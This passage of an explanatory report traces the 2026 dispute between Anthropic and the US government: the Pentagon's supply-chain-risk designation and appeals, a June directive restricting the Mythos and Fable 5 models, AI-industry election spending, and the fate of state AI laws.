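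In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company supported AI regulation, had kept its limits on use and had not supported Trump. The government included his January essay on AI risk in its court file, where it takes up 88 pages. But the passages that mattered in the case were about the subjects of the negotiations, surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than superintelligence or biological weapons.

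The usage limits best explain how the dispute started. Hegseth's rule covered all suppliers, he set his deadline over that one clause, and all three appeals judges wrote in April that a refusal by Anthropic prompted the designation. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints their order. The limits don't explain the scale of the punishment, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

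Security concerns are a weak explanation for the February measures. Officials who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software would hardly have threatened to force the company to supply it, or invited the company to help defend government networks. In April, Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use the model. The agencies' genuine interest in Mythos weakens the argument that the whole government saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

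The timing doesn't support partisan hiring as the cause of the conflict. Anthropic had hired former Biden officials by spring 2025, and the Pentagon still signed its agreement with the company that July. The hiring may have influenced the tone of the posts, but Trump and Hegseth didn't mention any of the hires.

Rivals had something to gain from the ban, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, but no evidence has emerged that a competitor asked for the designation. Parts of the industry came to Anthropic's defence. Microsoft filed a brief supporting it, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military leaders, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists employees of OpenAI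 and Google, writing in a personal capacity, and TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had both fought SB 53. Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan in Trump's White House, joined a brief as well. These supporters disagreed about AI regulation, but none of them wanted the government to be able to blacklist an American company over a contract.

### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos

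Relations had improved a little by early June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Then, on 12 June, the government told the company to let only US nationals use its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, that week. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the directive also applied to Anthropic's own employees, many of whom were foreign.

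Anthropic said the government had found a "jailbreak", a way for users to get round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company did not think the jailbreak was serious enough for such a drastic response, but it took both models down anyway.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing export controls. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that explicitly ruled out compulsory licences for AI models. The company subject to the controls was the first to face something like a compulsory licence, and Sacks had earlier accused it of wanting such licences.

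Albergotti raised the possibility that this was "political retribution" for the Pentagon dispute. He noted that no model has ever been immune to jailbreaks, so the government would have to restrict other companies too if it meant the directive as a real policy. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) likewise set the security explanation against "a backdrop of enmity".

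The security explanation is nevertheless stronger here than in February. Lutnick was not part of the contract dispute. Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, had taken safety concerns about the company to Bessent, whom one source considered "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. Amazon also builds its own models, but it had a lot to lose from a ban on Anthropic's best products, so commercial rivalry is an unlikely motive. Anthropic had itself announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

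Albergotti thought Anthropic bore some responsibility for the government's overreaction because it had lobbied harder than anyone for officials to take AI dangers seriously. If he is right, the company's warnings hurt it in June because officials believed them, not because officials dismissed them as Sacks had urged people to do. Lutnick's restriction made sense only if the warnings were at least partly true.

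The directive may have done little for security. An open-source AI platform argued that hackers tend to use open models anyway, so the restriction would mainly deprive defenders of good tools. Anthropic's staff were due to meet senior White House officials on the Monday after the directive arrived, and Lutnick soon discussed wider access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. The restriction was temporary, and by July a British government institute was testing Mythos 5.

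The Pentagon case lasted longer. The Defence Department reaffirmed its designation while the appeal was pending, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. After the September ruling, Hegseth posted, "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk." On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Lin's ruling remained in force after the September decision, so the wider ban on federal use stayed blocked, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems. In late 2026, some officials wanted to use Anthropic's models, although the defence secretary opposed any dealings with the company.

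### Election money

Companies and investors were also trying to change who made the laws. In August 2025, two months before Sacks's accusations, a network called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation in the 2026 elections. It works mainly through a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns but can't donate to candidates. The backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity, according to the Center for AI Safety. Meta set up a separate committee with tens of millions of dollars to support California candidates who opposed AI rules.

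Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, and hired two of its senior people. Fairshake had spent heavily to defeat candidates who were sceptical of cryptocurrency. A committee like this can also affect legislators it doesn't spend against. If it puts $5 million into each of 20 races, politicians in hundreds of others will wonder whether they could be next, and some may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk.

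Anthropic backed the other side in February 2026, announcing a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a Democrat from Americans for Responsible Innovation, had set up the effort with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The gift was a fifth of what Leading the Future had announced at its launch.

Sacks could cite this donation as evidence that Anthropic campaigns for regulation, which the company has never denied, but it doesn't support his claim that the regulation is meant to crush start-ups. Because the money went to both parties, it also weakens the idea that Anthropic was simply an arm of the Democrats. Trump banned Anthropic's products about two weeks after the donation, but neither he nor Hegseth mentioned the donation when announcing the measures.

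The industry's committee came before the October quarrel, so the quarrel can't have caused it. Both grew out of the fight over state laws in spring and summer 2025. The accusations and the election money were parts of the same campaign against state rules, even if nobody planned them together. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, lobbied against state laws, helped pay for the committee and had Sacks on its podcast.

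### Whether other developers became quieter

The punishment of Anthropic gave other companies a reason to keep quiet. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 people who had worked at major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about how the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Both groups wanted Anthropic to win, so they had reason to stress the danger, but the contractors' fear was plausible because Trump's post had wiped out a competitor's federal business in an afternoon.

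Few developers, if any, seem to have stopped talking about AI risk. In September 2026, Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, a far more alarming message than anything in Clark's essay. If Sacks meant his accusations to discredit such talk, they had failed within a year.

The companies were more careful about the issue that had got Anthropic into trouble, the American government's own use of AI. Hegseth told Amodei in February that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. OpenAI had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed in his leaked memo as "safety theater". He was hardly impartial, since he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the contract. But the OpenAI and Google employees who supported Anthropic in court did so as individuals, without their employers.

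This caution may have little to do with Anthropic's punishment. A company that sells to the military has always had a commercial reason not to lecture it, and some developers may sincerely think that elected officials should decide how to use a lawful tool. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart. But the Pentagon dispute made the consequences of objecting much clearer than Sacks's posts had.

### Congress and the states

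The nonprofits had no federal contracts to lose, so the administration had fewer ways to punish them. Some of their leaders were frightened in October 2025, when OpenAI's subpoenas coincided with Sacks's attacks, but the groups kept working and their position improved in some ways.

Safety-minded firms and groups did not get the binding federal law on frontier developers that most of them wanted. Trump's December 2025 order and White House pressure on Republican state legislators worked against them in the states, and the September 2026 accord left companies to police themselves. In early 2025, most advocates would have considered this a poor result.

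Sacks and his allies did not get the sweeping ban on state AI laws they had campaigned for. The Senate had already rejected it, and Platformer judged in May 2026 that the effort had become even less likely to succeed, because Mythos had alarmed officials and voters were turning against data centres. An executive order can threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of funding, but it can't repeal their laws.

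Advocates were only partly responsible for those changes. Pollsters asked people about AI and its regulation but seldom about Anthropic or the nonprofits, so it isn't clear that voters had heard of the dispute.

The accusations of 2025 would have mattered most obviously in the states, since Sacks was trying to discredit state regulation in particular. But California kept SB 53, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, little more than a week after Trump's order against such laws.
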